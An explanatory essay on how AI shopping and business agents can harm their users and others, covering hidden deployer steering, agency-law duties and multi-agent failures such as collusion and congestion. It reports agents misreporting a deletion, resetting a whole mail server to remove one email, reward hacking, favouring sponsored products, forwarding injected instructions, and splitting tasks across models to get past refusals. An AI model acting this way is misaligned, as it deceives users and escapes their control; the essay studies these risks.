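# Harms from AI agents that act for people and organisations in markets and institutions

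## AI agents, the people they act for, and the ways harm can arise

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from a person or an organisation and carries out the steps towards it itself, such as searching, messaging, signing or paying. Individuals use agents to shop and haggle, and firms use them to answer customers and set prices. Agents for the general public are very new. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released its first agent, Operator, in January 2025. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes Operator as using a web browser the way a person does, by typing, clicking and scrolling.

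People have long hired agents to sell a house or find a job for them, and economists call the person an agent acts for the principal. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues use the same word for whoever sends an AI agent into a market, whether a shopper or a business. They expect people to want AI agents for the same reasons they want human ones. The agent's time may be less valuable than the principal's, the agent may be better at the task, or the principal may prefer not to appear. A slightly worse choice can still be worthwhile if it takes the principal almost no effort, so a mediocre purchase is not by itself evidence of harm.

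### One purchase and the people in it

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a used bicycle for at most $100. The agent searches the listings, writes to several sellers and starts to bargain over a bicycle advertised at $110. The owner would take $80 if pressed.

| Role | Meaning | In the bicycle purchase |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent | An AI system that takes a goal and carries out the steps towards it itself | The software that searches, writes to sellers and makes offers |
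| Principal | The person or organisation for whom an agent acts | The user who wants a bicycle |
| Deployer | The company that runs the agent and offers it to the principal | The company whose app the user has on the phone |
| Counterparty | The person, firm or agent on the other side of a deal | The seller, or the seller's agent |
| Third party | Anyone whom a deal or decision affects and who is not a principal in it | Another shopper who wanted the same bicycle, or its rightful owner if the seller is a thief |

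The seller may have an agent too, which makes the seller another principal, and the two agents then negotiate with each other. One company may run both agents. Meta, for example, advertises its agent Muse for making purchases and also for getting more money when selling a car.

The user's instruction sets the kind of object and the highest price, and leaves the other decisions to the agent. The agent decides which sites to search, which listings to drop, whom to write to, what to reveal about the buyer, how low to open and when to give up. It also settles whatever the user didn't specify, including the frame size, the state of the brakes, how far is too far to travel, and whether a racing bicycle at $40 is a bargain or stolen. Delegation means giving an agent authority to decide and act within some limits, and here the user has put a number only on the price. The user may also be able to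 approve or reject the purchase before any money moves, if the product allows it.

This purchase can lead to harm in four ways. The agent may misunderstand its user, for instance by buying a bicycle that is in good condition but a child's size, or it may serve somebody else, for instance by favouring a shop that pays the deployer a commission. Economists study such losses as the principal-agent problem.

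Other harm comes from many agents acting at once. If someone lists a bicycle for sale and two hundred buyers' agents write within a minute, the seller may stop answering any of them. If those agents instead agree not to outbid each other, the seller gets $80 for a bicycle that would have sold for $100 in open bidding.

Differences in the quality of agents can also cause harm. A seller's agent that can infer the buyer's $100 ceiling from the buyer's messages may close at $99, where evenly matched agents might have settled near $90. One side may also have no agent. For example, a shopper who reads the listings after work may find that other people's agents bought the good bicycles before noon. Agentic inequality refers to disparities that come from unequal access to agents and from differences in their quality and number.

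Giving everybody an equally good agent would narrow the gap between the two negotiators, and between the shopper with an agent and the one without. It would not supply a frame size that was missing from an instruction. The seller would probably get more messages, because every shopper would have an agent to write them.

### Acting instead of advising

A price-comparison site or a chatbot that drafts a message to the seller can also help with a purchase, but the user still has to act. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) illustrates the difference with email. A chatbot helps a person word a reply, while an agent can, at least in theory, receive a colleague's message, work out what its user would want to say, and send the answer. Bad advice does damage only if the user acts on it, but an agent's mistake may already have taken effect by the time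 the user hears of it. Money may have left the account, or a seller may be holding the user to an offer.

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish a direct approach, in which the agent does the whole task, from an advisory one, in which it helps a person do the task better, for example by adapting a job-seeker's CV to each vacancy. One product can do both, as when an agent gives advice by comparing bicycles and then acts by reserving one.

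Agents also take many steps between one human decision and the next. *The Coasean Singularity?* gives the example of Deep Research, a Google product that takes a question in ordinary language, searches the web repeatedly, evaluates what it finds and writes a report, with nobody checking the stages in between. A shopping agent works in much the same way until checkout, where the main consumer products now ask for approval. That approval is a safeguard against unwanted charges, but a user asked to approve one bicycle at one price may never see the thirty listings the agent discarded, which might include a better bicycle.

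Requiring an agent to seek approval more often would catch more errors but save its principal less time. Shahidi and colleagues therefore treat deciding when an agent should act alone or defer to its principal as a central design problem, separate from learning what the principal wants. Hadfield and Koh similarly think that some gap between what people want and what their agents choose is inevitable, and that designers decide how an agent handles it.

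An agent also deals with other agents. A comparison site just gives its reader a list, whereas an agent makes offers to a counterparty who responds and who may also be software. The outcome then depends on how both parties, or everyone in a larger group, behave, so testing one agent alone will not reveal it. Hadfield and Koh warn that even slight differences between how people and AI agents behave can grow large once many of them interact. When they wrote, in September 2025, few tests measured how agents perform in groups.

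### What people can use in December 2026

Meta launched its Muse agent on 8 September 2026 for adults in the United States. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, the agent can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. It asks for approval before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and it shows the user a record of everything it has done and plans to do. Most of these features are free.

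On 21 October Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave financial analysts the first usage figures for Muse. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up, and a quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, also reported that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. The figures come from Meta itself and don't show how many of those people have bought anything. If they are accurate, Muse had about 2.5 million daily users within six weeks. By 9 November it had more than 11 million users in total, according to Ingham (2026), in *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks*.

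Muse launched in Britain later that month. Adults there can ask Muse to look for a gift, then close the app while Muse compares the options. The shopper must still approve each purchase separately, even after connecting the shop and saving a payment method (GeekRadar, *Meta launches Muse in the UK*, 2026).

OpenAI's agents, called Dots, also appeared in September, at first only for individual subscribers on a plan that cost $100 a month. On 2 December OpenAI extended them to its $20 plan and to the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). A Dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts its user lets it access. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television that goes on sale for $300 less a few weeks after the user bought it. The Dot notices,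 checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

OpenAI's Dots AI agents gained a dedicated way to pay on 13 November. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a digital wallet that lets agents pay without access to the user's card details and requires a security check for every purchase. The user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and confirms with, for example, a fingerprint or face scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). The wallet was first available on the $100 plan in the United States. By 2 December, American subscribers to the $20 plan could also use it (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*).

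OpenAI says that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. Far fewer people must have a Dot, since Dots come with paid plans. Muse is free for ordinary use, but Meta charges for heavier use and more advanced models. What people can use therefore already depends partly on what they can pay.

AI agents make a small but growing share of searches at the British department store John Lewis, which said in September that the share was 2.5%, up from 0.3% a year earlier. The figure appears in Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), which covers a report by a group of banks that includes NatWest and Bank of America. The banks found that customers were keen on shopping agents but worried that an agent might buy the wrong thing, spend too much or lose their money to a scam. These worries don't show how often such losses occur. Customers also did not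 know whether they would have protection, or whom to approach if something went wrong.

### What firms use, and what is still on trial

Firms have let software act for them for longer than consumers have. Hadfield and Koh note that algorithms already set prices on digital platforms, and algorithmic pricing reached Germany's petrol stations in 2017. Many pricing programs are much narrower than Muse or a Dot because they only adjust a price. But they can do so without asking anyone each time, which gives them more freedom than either consumer product has at the checkout.

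Businesses use AI agents in customer service to deal with customers or with customers' own agents. A shopper who has never used an agent may therefore already be dealing with one that acts for the shop. Shahidi and colleagues list Decagon and Sierra, which sell customer service agents, among the providers that adapt another company's AI model to a particular job.

Payments between agents are at an earlier stage. Mastercard launched a service in June 2026 that lets agents transact with each other, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026), but the kind of trade it is meant for has yet to develop. Christian Rau, a senior vice president at Mastercard, presented agent-to-agent payment as a way to support new uses involving very small, very frequent payments, as reported in EconoTimes' *Mastercard Executive Outlines Two Payment Flows for Agentic Commerce*. In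 late October, merchants and payment processors were still preparing even for ordinary card purchases by agents, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026).

A standard way for a shopper's agent to deal with a shop's agent is also still in development. Meta is working with the retailer Walmart and Shopify, which provides software for online shops, on the Personal Agent Protocol, a set of rules for secure exchanges between these agents. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told analysts in October that adoption would probably be uneven because some businesses do not want to give up their direct relationship with customers, Osmonbekov reported. For now, consumer agents mostly use websites designed for people, and some retailers and service providers ban them.

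Meta's and OpenAI's agents both still stop for the user's approval before paying. Neither company yet offers a version of the bicycle purchase in which the user states a goal and a spending limit and hears nothing more until the bicycle arrives. Steele reported that when OpenAI launched the wallet, the company said it expected users to delegate more of the purchase to their agents over time.

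## The view that harm comes from the gap between a person and their agent

Users see less of how an agent carries out a purchase as they hand more of it over. Many economists, lawyers and computer scientists who study AI agents think harm starts here. In their view, it can happen whether or not anyone else has an agent, or a better one. The person gives up control to save effort, and the agent then does something the person would not have chosen with the same information.

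The worry is much older than AI. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) names a 1976 paper on company managers, by the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling, as the classic statement of it. A manager who owns the whole company pays the full price of an expensive office, but one who owns a tenth of it pays only a tenth, and the other shareholders pay the rest. Shareholders can watch the manager, and the manager can offer reassurances such as audited accounts, but both cost money. Jensen and Meckling defined the cost of having an agent as these expenses plus the loss that remains despite them. Some loss nearly always remains, because it makes no sense to spend a dollar on checking that saves less than a dollar.

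### What the principal cannot see

Principals often cannot tell how well an agent is serving them. Economists call the problem hidden knowledge when the agent knows something relevant that the principal doesn't, as when a job applicant knows their own weaknesses better than the employer does. They call it hidden action when the principal cannot observe what the agent does, such as how hard an employee works when alone. Kolt finds both problems in AI agents. A user can't easily tell beforehand whether a general-purpose assistant is good at judging used bicycles. Once the bicycle arrives, the user still may not know whether the agent compared thirty listings or three, and a poor bicycle could be the result of bad luck rather than a poor search.

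House sales show how much this gap can cost. In *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, Levitt and Syverson (2008) compared homes that estate agents sold for clients with the agents' own homes. After adjusting for recorded differences between the houses, they found that the agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more, or $11,100 on a $300,000 house, and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

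Commission can explain why an agent might hurry a client. An agent who personally keeps 1.5% of the price earns $150 by holding out for an extra $10,000, which takes another week or two of viewings. Most of the rest goes to the owner. The agent does better by persuading the owner that an early offer is good, and an owner who knows less about the local market will find it hard to disagree. Estate agents may also look after their own houses better in ways that sales records miss, which could account for part of the difference. But Levitt and Syverson found larger distortions where the agent's information advantage was greater, which fits the theory.

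The agents knew how to get the higher price, because they got it when selling their own homes, but they had little reason to wait for it on a client's behalf, so more skilful agents would not have helped these owners.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a solution that works in theory, which is to sell the project to the agent. The agent pays the principal a fixed sum and keeps whatever the project earns, so the agent bears the cost of every careless decision. An estate agent who sells their own home is in this position. The solution works only if the agent can afford the price and doesn't mind the risk, which rules out most human agents. An AI agent has no money of its own to lose, so its principal has to rely on instructions.

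### Why instructions are always incomplete

Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, start from a contract that looks complete, for 100 pounds of peas to be delivered next Tuesday for $200. It doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. People leave such gaps because they can't foresee everything, and because writing a term for each thing they do foresee would cost more than it is worth. They also leave out matters that no court could verify afterwards. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose, expecting to know more by the time it matters.

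AI developers have the same difficulty. They often train a system with a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does. OpenAI once trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. The system scored highly by circling the same few targets and never finished the race.

Contracts between people also have gaps, but people fill most of them sensibly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who earns a fixed amount for each box carried across a room. One day a vase is in the way. The contract does not mention vases, but the worker walks around it because breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job, damaging their reputation or feeling ashamed. Law and custom have added an unwritten term to the worker's contract, whereas a robot rewarded only for moving boxes would go straight through the vase.

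A rule about vases, or a general rule against disturbing things, would not help the designer much. The boxes might hold medical equipment that injured people need at once, in which case nobody would care about the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing down all of a community's norms is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They want AI systems that can work out which norms apply, as the worker does.

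Language models have narrowed this part of the gap since 2018. Their training text describes many everyday tasks, and Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, expect that further training in following instructions also helps them infer what a request leaves out. A current agent would probably avoid the vase, but it would not know that the person buying a bicycle lives on the fourth floor and needs a light one unless the buyer had mentioned it somewhere the agent could look. Riedl and Desai also cite a shopping agent that paid $31.43, including taxes and fees, for a dozen eggs. Few users would think to forbid that, and a fixed limit on egg prices could leave them with no eggs when bird flu pushes prices up.

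Stating one goal precisely can make an agent worse at the others. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take an example from the economics of pay, in which a school rewards teachers for their pupils' test scores and gets more test practice and less creative problem-solving. The school may do better to pay a flat salary. Kolt expects AI agents to have the same weakness, and gives the example of an agent that runs an online shop and uses ethically dubious means to make a profit, which is easy to measure. In the bicycle purchase, the user can see the price at once but may not find out about the brakes for a week. An agent that a company has trained to save users money could therefore buy many of them bicycles with bad brakes.

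An agent can also ask its principal for clarification, though this takes up some of the time the agent was meant to save. American law sometimes requires human agents to do this, and Kolt suggests training AI agents to be unsure of their principals' goals so that they ask more often.

### Pay, dismissal and reputation

Besides giving instructions, employers can offer a bonus or threaten dismissal, and employees have reputations to protect. AI agents have no bills to pay or career to advance, and Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that they pursue interests of their own. An agent without self-interest seems easier to manage in one respect, but its principal also loses the usual means of keeping it in line.

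A share of the profits does not motivate software that has no use for money. Designers might make an AI agent care about its own finances, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to control. In many cases, pay would also fail to prevent harm, because it does not make an agent more competent. Kolt points out that a company's chief executive may know what shareholders want and choose otherwise, whereas an AI agent often fails because the task is unlike anything in its training.

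Dismissal and disgrace do not deter an agent that is indifferent to them. Switching an agent off may be expensive once a business depends on it. Watching it closely is hard because it works so fast, and a user who reads every step might as well do the job. Companies can have a second AI system watch the first, but Kolt warns that the second system can fail in the same ways and that people may pay less attention because it is there.

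The company behind the agent does have revenue and a reputation, and it loses money when users leave. Kolt cites the argument that AI producers may be highly sensitive to reputation and could train their agents accordingly. This gives users some leverage, provided they can tell when an agent has served them badly. Bad service is easier to detect in AI agents than in estate agents, because developers can make AI agents keep detailed records and researchers can run experiments on them that would be impossible with people. For example, a tester could give an agent the same shopping task a hundred times with a commission on offer and a hundred times without, though few users could do this themselves.

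### A cheaper offer that the user never sees

Riedl, a computer scientist, and Desai, a legal scholar, describe a user who asks an AI agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, but buys it at $450 because the deployer has a deal with that seller. The user gets the item within budget and never learns of the cheaper offer. Riedl and Desai call this the agentic loyalty problem. A human agent who did the same would have broken the duty of loyalty, the legal duty to put the principal's interests first.

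Deployers can easily install such a preference, because they routinely add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions the user does not see, to whatever the user types. Riedl and Desai note that OpenAI's published rules for its models, as of February 2025, ranked instructions from the platform and the developer above those from the user. A line in the system prompt that favoured certain sellers could therefore override the user's interest in a low price. The usual training goals of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness would not clearly rule this out either, since the agent did the task within its limit and caused no apparent harm. Riedl and Desai want developers to make loyalty a training goal as well.

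Whether users catch this depends on whether checking is worth their time. The two offers are $25 apart, so if an agent steers its user to the more expensive one in 30% of purchases, the user's expected loss is 0.3 × $25, or $7.50 per purchase. If searching the shops again takes time worth $10 to the user, a sensible user doesn't check, because the time is worth more than the expected saving, and the loss persists.

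More generally, checking is worthwhile only when the chance of steering multiplied by the price difference is greater than the cost of the check. With these prices, a deployer could steer almost 40% of purchases before checking became worthwhile. If the offers were $250 apart, the limit would be 4%. Hidden steering should therefore last longest in small, frequent purchases, which people are also most likely to delegate without much thought. A user who never checks cannot tell whether the deployer is steering 30% of their purchases or none.

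Checking makes more sense for a group than for one person. Over a million such purchases, users would lose $7.5 million. A consumer organisation could spend $10,000 checking a random thousand of those purchases, at $10 a check, and learn the rate of steering to within about three percentage points. Giving everyone the same agent would not remove the loss, because the agent's deal with the seller would then affect everyone.

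Meta plans to charge businesses when its Muse agent helps them complete a sale, which makes the example less hypothetical. If every shop paid the same flat fee, Meta would gain nothing by sending a buyer to one shop over another. It would still earn more from a purchase than from advice to buy nothing. A percentage fee would also make the $450 offer worth more to Meta than the $425 one. Charging a fee is not evidence that Meta steers buyers.

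Riedl and Desai's disclosure problem concerns the person on the other side of the deal. A seller who deals with a human agent may want to know who is behind the offer and whether that person can pay. If a human agent conceals that there is a principal, the law lets the seller treat the agent as the buyer and sue for the money, but a seller can't sue software. Card payments solve much of this, because a shop gets a payment guarantee before it sends anything. The risk is greater when an agent can make promises before it pays. Riedl and Desai's example is bots that book restaurant tables and resell the reservations, which leaves the restaurant with an empty table if no one comes. Likewise, a buyer's agent might reserve three bicycles and collect one.

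### One agent with several masters

Companies other than the deployer also influence an agent. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, describe a chain in which one company trains the model, another may host it and set policies for its use, and a developer adds tools and standing instructions before the user makes a request. Human agents also face competing pressures, such as a commission that tempts a broker, but the broker's judgement remains their own, whereas the company that trains a model shapes its judgement. Cheong and colleagues conclude that nobody can say for certain who an AI agent's principal is.

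Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an agent may serve alongside its user's. They worry that users will take no precautions because they believe they alone control the agent. They also expect advertisers to put more money into AI development as agents take over web browsing from people, which would give advertisers a new and less visible way to influence purchases. People with technical skills and their own data can adapt an agent to their needs, while others have to take what a company offers, so the same product may serve some users' interests better than others'.

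Stocker and Lehr make an argument about incentives but give no measurements. But Cheong and colleagues cite a test in which most of 23 language models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents.

Having several masters can sometimes benefit the public. An agent that obeyed only its user would help that user commit fraud, and Cheong and colleagues accept that such undivided loyalty could be dangerous. A trainer's rule against buying stolen goods protects the bicycle's rightful owner, while a deployer's rule favouring a partner shop protects only the deployer's income. Whom each instruction is meant to benefit therefore matters more than how many parties shape the agent.

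Riedl and Desai imagine a case that is harder to classify. An agent passes over the cheapest record player because a seller with a higher price has promised to help end animal cruelty, a cause that fits the values the agent's developer trained into it. Nobody takes a secret commission, but the user pays extra for a cause they didn't choose. They might have been glad to support it if the agent had told them about both offers.

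### Four duties of a good agent

American agency law offers a standard for judging such cases. Courts and legislatures treat the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of that law, as authoritative. Cheong and colleagues argue that current AI agents cannot fulfil any of the four duties they take from it.

| Duty | What a human agent owes the principal | In the bicycle purchase | The shortcoming Cheong and colleagues see in AI agents |
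|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | To act for the principal alone and make no secret profit | Pick the best bicycle for the buyer, whichever shop pays the deployer | Training and system prompts carry the provider's interests |
| Disclosure | To pass on facts the principal would want to know | Mention the cheaper listing and any commission | The reasons an agent gives may not be those behind its choice |
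| Care | To be as competent and diligent as a reasonable agent in that role | Ask the seller about the brakes | Results vary from run to run, and no profession has set a standard |
| Obedience | To stay within its authority and follow lawful instructions | Spend no more than $100, and refuse to buy a bicycle that the buyer knows is stolen | Agents miss some instructions and comply with some they should refuse |

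The duties cover much of what a principal would otherwise have to spell out in instructions. Riedl and Desai give the example of a principal who wants a document delivered by ten the next morning for at most $100. One courier charges $95 and the postal service charges $75. An agent who picks the courier because the post has been unreliable has probably acted within its authority, though nobody mentioned reliability. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded its authority and may owe the principal the extra $50. If the principal sends an agent to buy goods for $10,000 and the agent gets them for $9,000, the duty of loyalty means the agent can't keep the difference, even if the principal never forbade it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) lists further duties, such as keeping the principal's property separate from the agent's own.

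Cheong and colleagues support their argument with several failures by AI agents. One agent assured a researcher that it had deleted certain names, when it had removed them from a stored file but still had them in the current session. Another reset an entire mail server to delete a single email. Costs are also hard to predict, because one model used up to 30 times as much computing on some attempts at a coding task as on others at the same task. These cases show that AI agents can fall far short of what people would expect from a human agent, but not how often they do. Human agents, including estate agents, also break these duties. Cheong and colleagues say that the failures reflect the systems of the time and may look different a year later.

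### Is the old duty enough?

We wouldn't need a new theory to deal with a human broker who hid the $425 offer to earn a commission. The simplest response when an AI agent does the same is to place the broker's duty on the deployer. *Agents Aren't Agents*, which appears to be an earlier version of the paper by Cheong and colleagues, argues for this by elimination. Software can't be the legal agent, because it can't make agreements or own property. It also can't be a subagent, a helper whom an agent appoints, because a subagent must answer personally to the principal. That leaves the company that provides the service, which would be fully responsible for what its software does. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, which presents a report by Sally Hubbard, also recommends applying traditional duties to AI agents that do the work of human ones.

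Others doubt that the existing rules are enough. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, thinks current agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with the hidden parties behind an agent, but would adapt it rather than replace it. Cheong and colleagues would divide responsibility among the companies in the chain. They point to American law on investment advisers, which coordinates the responsibilities of advisers, brokers and the firms that hold clients' money.

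For the $450 purchase, the old duty seems sufficient. The deployer made the deal with the seller, knows about it and can delete the instruction. It also has money and a reputation to lose, so it doesn't matter that the software has neither. The case is harder if the preference came from the training of a model that the deployer bought from another company, because the deployer may not know the preference exists. Even then, the deployer is much better placed than a user to test for it. The duty's practical weakness is that companies can narrow it in their terms of service. Whether courts would hold them to more depends on liability law.

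Loyalty is harder to apply when one company serves both sides, as Meta does with Muse. Two Muse users may well haggle over the same bicycle. A human agent may act for both parties if both give informed consent, but Kolt considers it highly impractical, if not impossible, to get specific consent from the thousands or millions of people who use a popular agent. The company would still be working for both users even if it kept their information apart and favoured neither.

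A duty of loyalty would also not have stopped the agent from buying a child's bicycle for an adult who forgot to give a size. No one had a conflict of interest, and a deployer that earned no commissions could make the same mistake. The relevant duty is care, which has little practical effect until someone decides what a competent shopping agent should ask before it buys.

Even a clear duty does little to help users who can't tell when a company has broken it. Cheong and colleagues propose that AI companies record each time a provider's rules or incentives override the user's goals. The user with an expected loss of $7.50 on the $450 purchase has no reason to spend $10 checking it, but would have one if such a record, or a second agent that searched the shops again, cut the cost to $5.

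## The view that harm comes from many agents acting at once

Some computer scientists and economists think agents would still do a lot of harm even if every deployer fulfilled the duties of loyalty and care and every agent did exactly what its user wanted. They argue that what each user gets also depends on what everybody else's agents do.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives the fullest account of this view. It leaves out harms that could arise in much the same way with only one AI system, and divides the rest into three kinds according to the agents' objectives and whether we want the agents to cooperate.

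Miscoordination happens when agents with the same or compatible goals fail to fit their actions together. Conflict happens when agents with different goals end up with an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and no worse for the others. Examples include wars, lawsuits, and sales that fall through even though both sides would have gained. Collusion happens when agents cooperate at someone else's expense, as when two shops' agents keep prices high.

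### Three agents and four meeting times

Three colleagues want to meet, and four times suit all of them equally well. Each has an agent that must pick a time without contacting the others, and the meeting takes place only if all three agents pick the same one. If the agents pick at random, the second and third each have a 1 in 4 chance of matching the first, so the chance that all three match is 1 in 16. With five agents, it falls to 1 in 256.

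None of these agents has misunderstood its user. A more capable agent could not work out the best time, because all the times are equally good. A convention, such as always taking the earliest slot, would help only if all the agents shared it. If two agents always take the earliest slot and the third always takes the latest, the three never choose the same slot, which is worse than picking at random.

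Hammond and colleagues produced a failure of this kind with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They trained one copy on the American rule of moving right for an emergency vehicle and another on the Indian rule of moving left. Either rule works well when everyone follows it, but together the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

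### A sale that both agents refuse

Suppose a buyer values a good at 100 and the seller's cost is 60. The surplus is 40, and any price between 60 and 100 leaves both better off than no sale. Each principal tells their agent to insist on 30 of the 40. The buyer's agent refuses to pay more than 70, and the seller's agent refuses to take less than 90. Their demands add up to 60, but there is only 40 to share, so the agents make no deal and their principals lose all 40.

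Neither instruction was foolish. If two flexible agents would split the surplus evenly, the possible gains are as follows.

| | Seller's agent is flexible | Seller's agent insists on 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's agent is flexible | 20 each | Buyer 10, seller 30 |
| Buyer's agent insists on 30 | Buyer 30, seller 10 | No deal, 0 each |

A principal gains an extra 10 by insisting if the other agent is flexible, but does better to be flexible and take 10 if the other agent insists. Each principal has to choose without knowing what the other has chosen. If each insists half the time, insisting and being flexible both bring in 15 on average, so neither can do better by changing how often they insist. But both agents then insist in a quarter of all negotiations, and those sales fail.

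In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) explains why somebody would want a delegate who can't give way. His example is a house worth $20,000 to its buyer. The seller may not believe a buyer who claims that $16,000 is the limit. But suppose the buyer is a company whose board has authorised its agent to pay no more than $16,000 and can't meet again for months. A seller who knows this can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The agent gets the lower price because it can't agree to a higher one.

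The seller can use the same tactic. Schelling imagines two people who bargain by letter, in a society where a signed offer binds its writer absolutely. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, and then neither can accept the other's price. The tactic also requires the other side to know about the limit and believe it, since a secret limit only makes the agent less flexible.

People who want a stubborn negotiator have usually had to settle for whoever was available. An estate agent on commission, for example, is often too eager to close. Hadfield and Koh point out that designers can choose an AI agent's aims much more freely. They describe a two-stage game in which people first choose their agents' aims and the agents then bargain. Each person has a reason to choose an agent that puts less weight on reaching a deal than they do. Hadfield and Koh warn that this could become a race to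 the bottom that destroys the surplus, but they don't estimate how often that would happen.

Today's consumer agents are probably not very good at this tactic, because someone who uses Meta's Muse or one of OpenAI's Dots can raise the limit in seconds, and a seller who knows this has reason to hold out. A large company is more believable when its agent applies one discount policy to thousands of customers, because a concession to one might become a concession to all. Companies can also use agents to bargain with suppliers that were too small to be worth an employee's time. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) notes that both gains and systematic errors then spread across many deals. A company that makes its agent slightly too stubborn would lose deals with all those suppliers at once.

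### When booking and switching cost nothing

Agents can also do harm without bargaining. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. Suppose a town has 2,000 restaurant tables and 400 groups who want to eat out. If each group's agent reserves five tables, every restaurant is fully booked. The next group can't get a table, even though 1,600 of the tables have nobody coming. A user whose agent reserved only one table would have less choice and would barely improve things for anyone else.

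Economists call this congestion. Hadfield and Koh ask whether it could cancel out the gains from easier search, but don't reach a conclusion. The answer probably depends on whether the person being contacted has limited time or space. A website can show its prices to a million agents, but a private seller can't answer two hundred messages, and an employer may struggle with thousands of applications.

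Bank deposits are a more serious case. Most people leave their savings where they are because moving them is a nuisance. An agent could check interest rates every hour and move the money whenever another bank paid more, to its user's benefit. If millions of agents did this, a bank could lose much of its funding in an afternoon. Hammond and colleagues observe that many social arrangements work only because people are limited in number and in what they can do, and that identifying these arrangements could reveal failures before they happen.

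One could fairly blame the hoarding on a bad rule, since a restaurant that charged for late cancellations would stop most of it. But the fee works by changing what is good for the user, which supports the view that agents which serve their users well are not enough to prevent harm. Without the fee, giving everyone an equally good agent would book up the restaurants faster.

### Seven things that make these failures more likely

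Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors, which can contribute to more than one kind of failure. Most of the examples below are theirs.

| Risk factor | How it leads to harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One side knows something the other can't check | Buyers can't tell whether a used car is sound, so they won't pay what a sound one is worth and its owner keeps it |
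| Network effects | Faults grow or spread as agents pass things on | GPT-3.5 rewrote news articles eight times, and its score on factual questions about them fell from 96% to under 60% |
| Selection pressures | Companies and users keep the agents that win, whatever the cost to others | A trading firm keeps only the agents that beat their rivals, so agents that make rivals lose survive |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to each other's reactions | Two pricing programs on Amazon responded to each other until both were asking $24 million for a biology textbook |
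| Commitment and trust | People can't rely on a promise, or they use a binding one as a threat | A buyer won't pay first and a seller won't deliver first, so they don't trade |
| Emergent agency | A group acts as if it had a goal or ability that no member has | Moderation programs that each filter posts or raise engagement together shift the political views of a site's users |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers use many agents, or get one agent to infect others | An agent reads a malicious instruction and forwards it to every agent it deals with |

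The strength of the evidence for these examples varies. The events involving the textbook happened in 2011, the article rewriting was an experiment, and the moderation programs are hypothetical. Hammond and colleagues knew of no case in which advanced AI agents had formed a dangerous collective of that kind.

Information asymmetries can ruin a deal even between two excellent agents. Suppose the buyer's agent knows that the good is worth 100 to its user, but thinks the seller's cost is equally likely to be 60 or 90. An offer just above 90 always succeeds and gains about 10. An offer just above 60 succeeds half the time and gains about 40 when it does, or 20 on average. A good agent therefore makes the low offer, and the sale fails whenever the cost is 90, although a price of 95 would have suited both sides. The seller's agent can't solve this by stating its cost, because a seller with a cost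 of 60 would also claim 90. Hammond and colleagues conclude that more capable AI may not prevent such failures, because they result from incentives rather than a lack of skill.

The best-known case of destabilising dynamics is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading programs were buying and selling much faster than people could follow, and trading volume was almost eight times that of the same period a day earlier. Later studies found that the programs contributed to the crash but did not start it. They were also far simpler than today's AI agents, so the crash is better evidence about the effects of fast trading than about the effects of more intelligent agents.

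### Why tests of one agent miss the problem

A company might test two versions of a buyer's agent, one flexible and one that insists on 30, against a flexible seller. The flexible version gains 20 and the insistent one gains 30, so the company releases the insistent one. If a company that makes sellers' agents runs the same kind of test, it also releases an insistent agent. The two agents then never make a deal, which is the worst result in the table of gains, even though both companies tested carefully.

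*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that safety tests of single agents can't predict collusion or failures that spread from one agent to another. Two models could each pass a test that they would fail together. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers tried to get AI models to write code with security holes. The researchers succeeded less than 3% of the time with single models, but 43% of the time when they split the work between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker one that doesn't.

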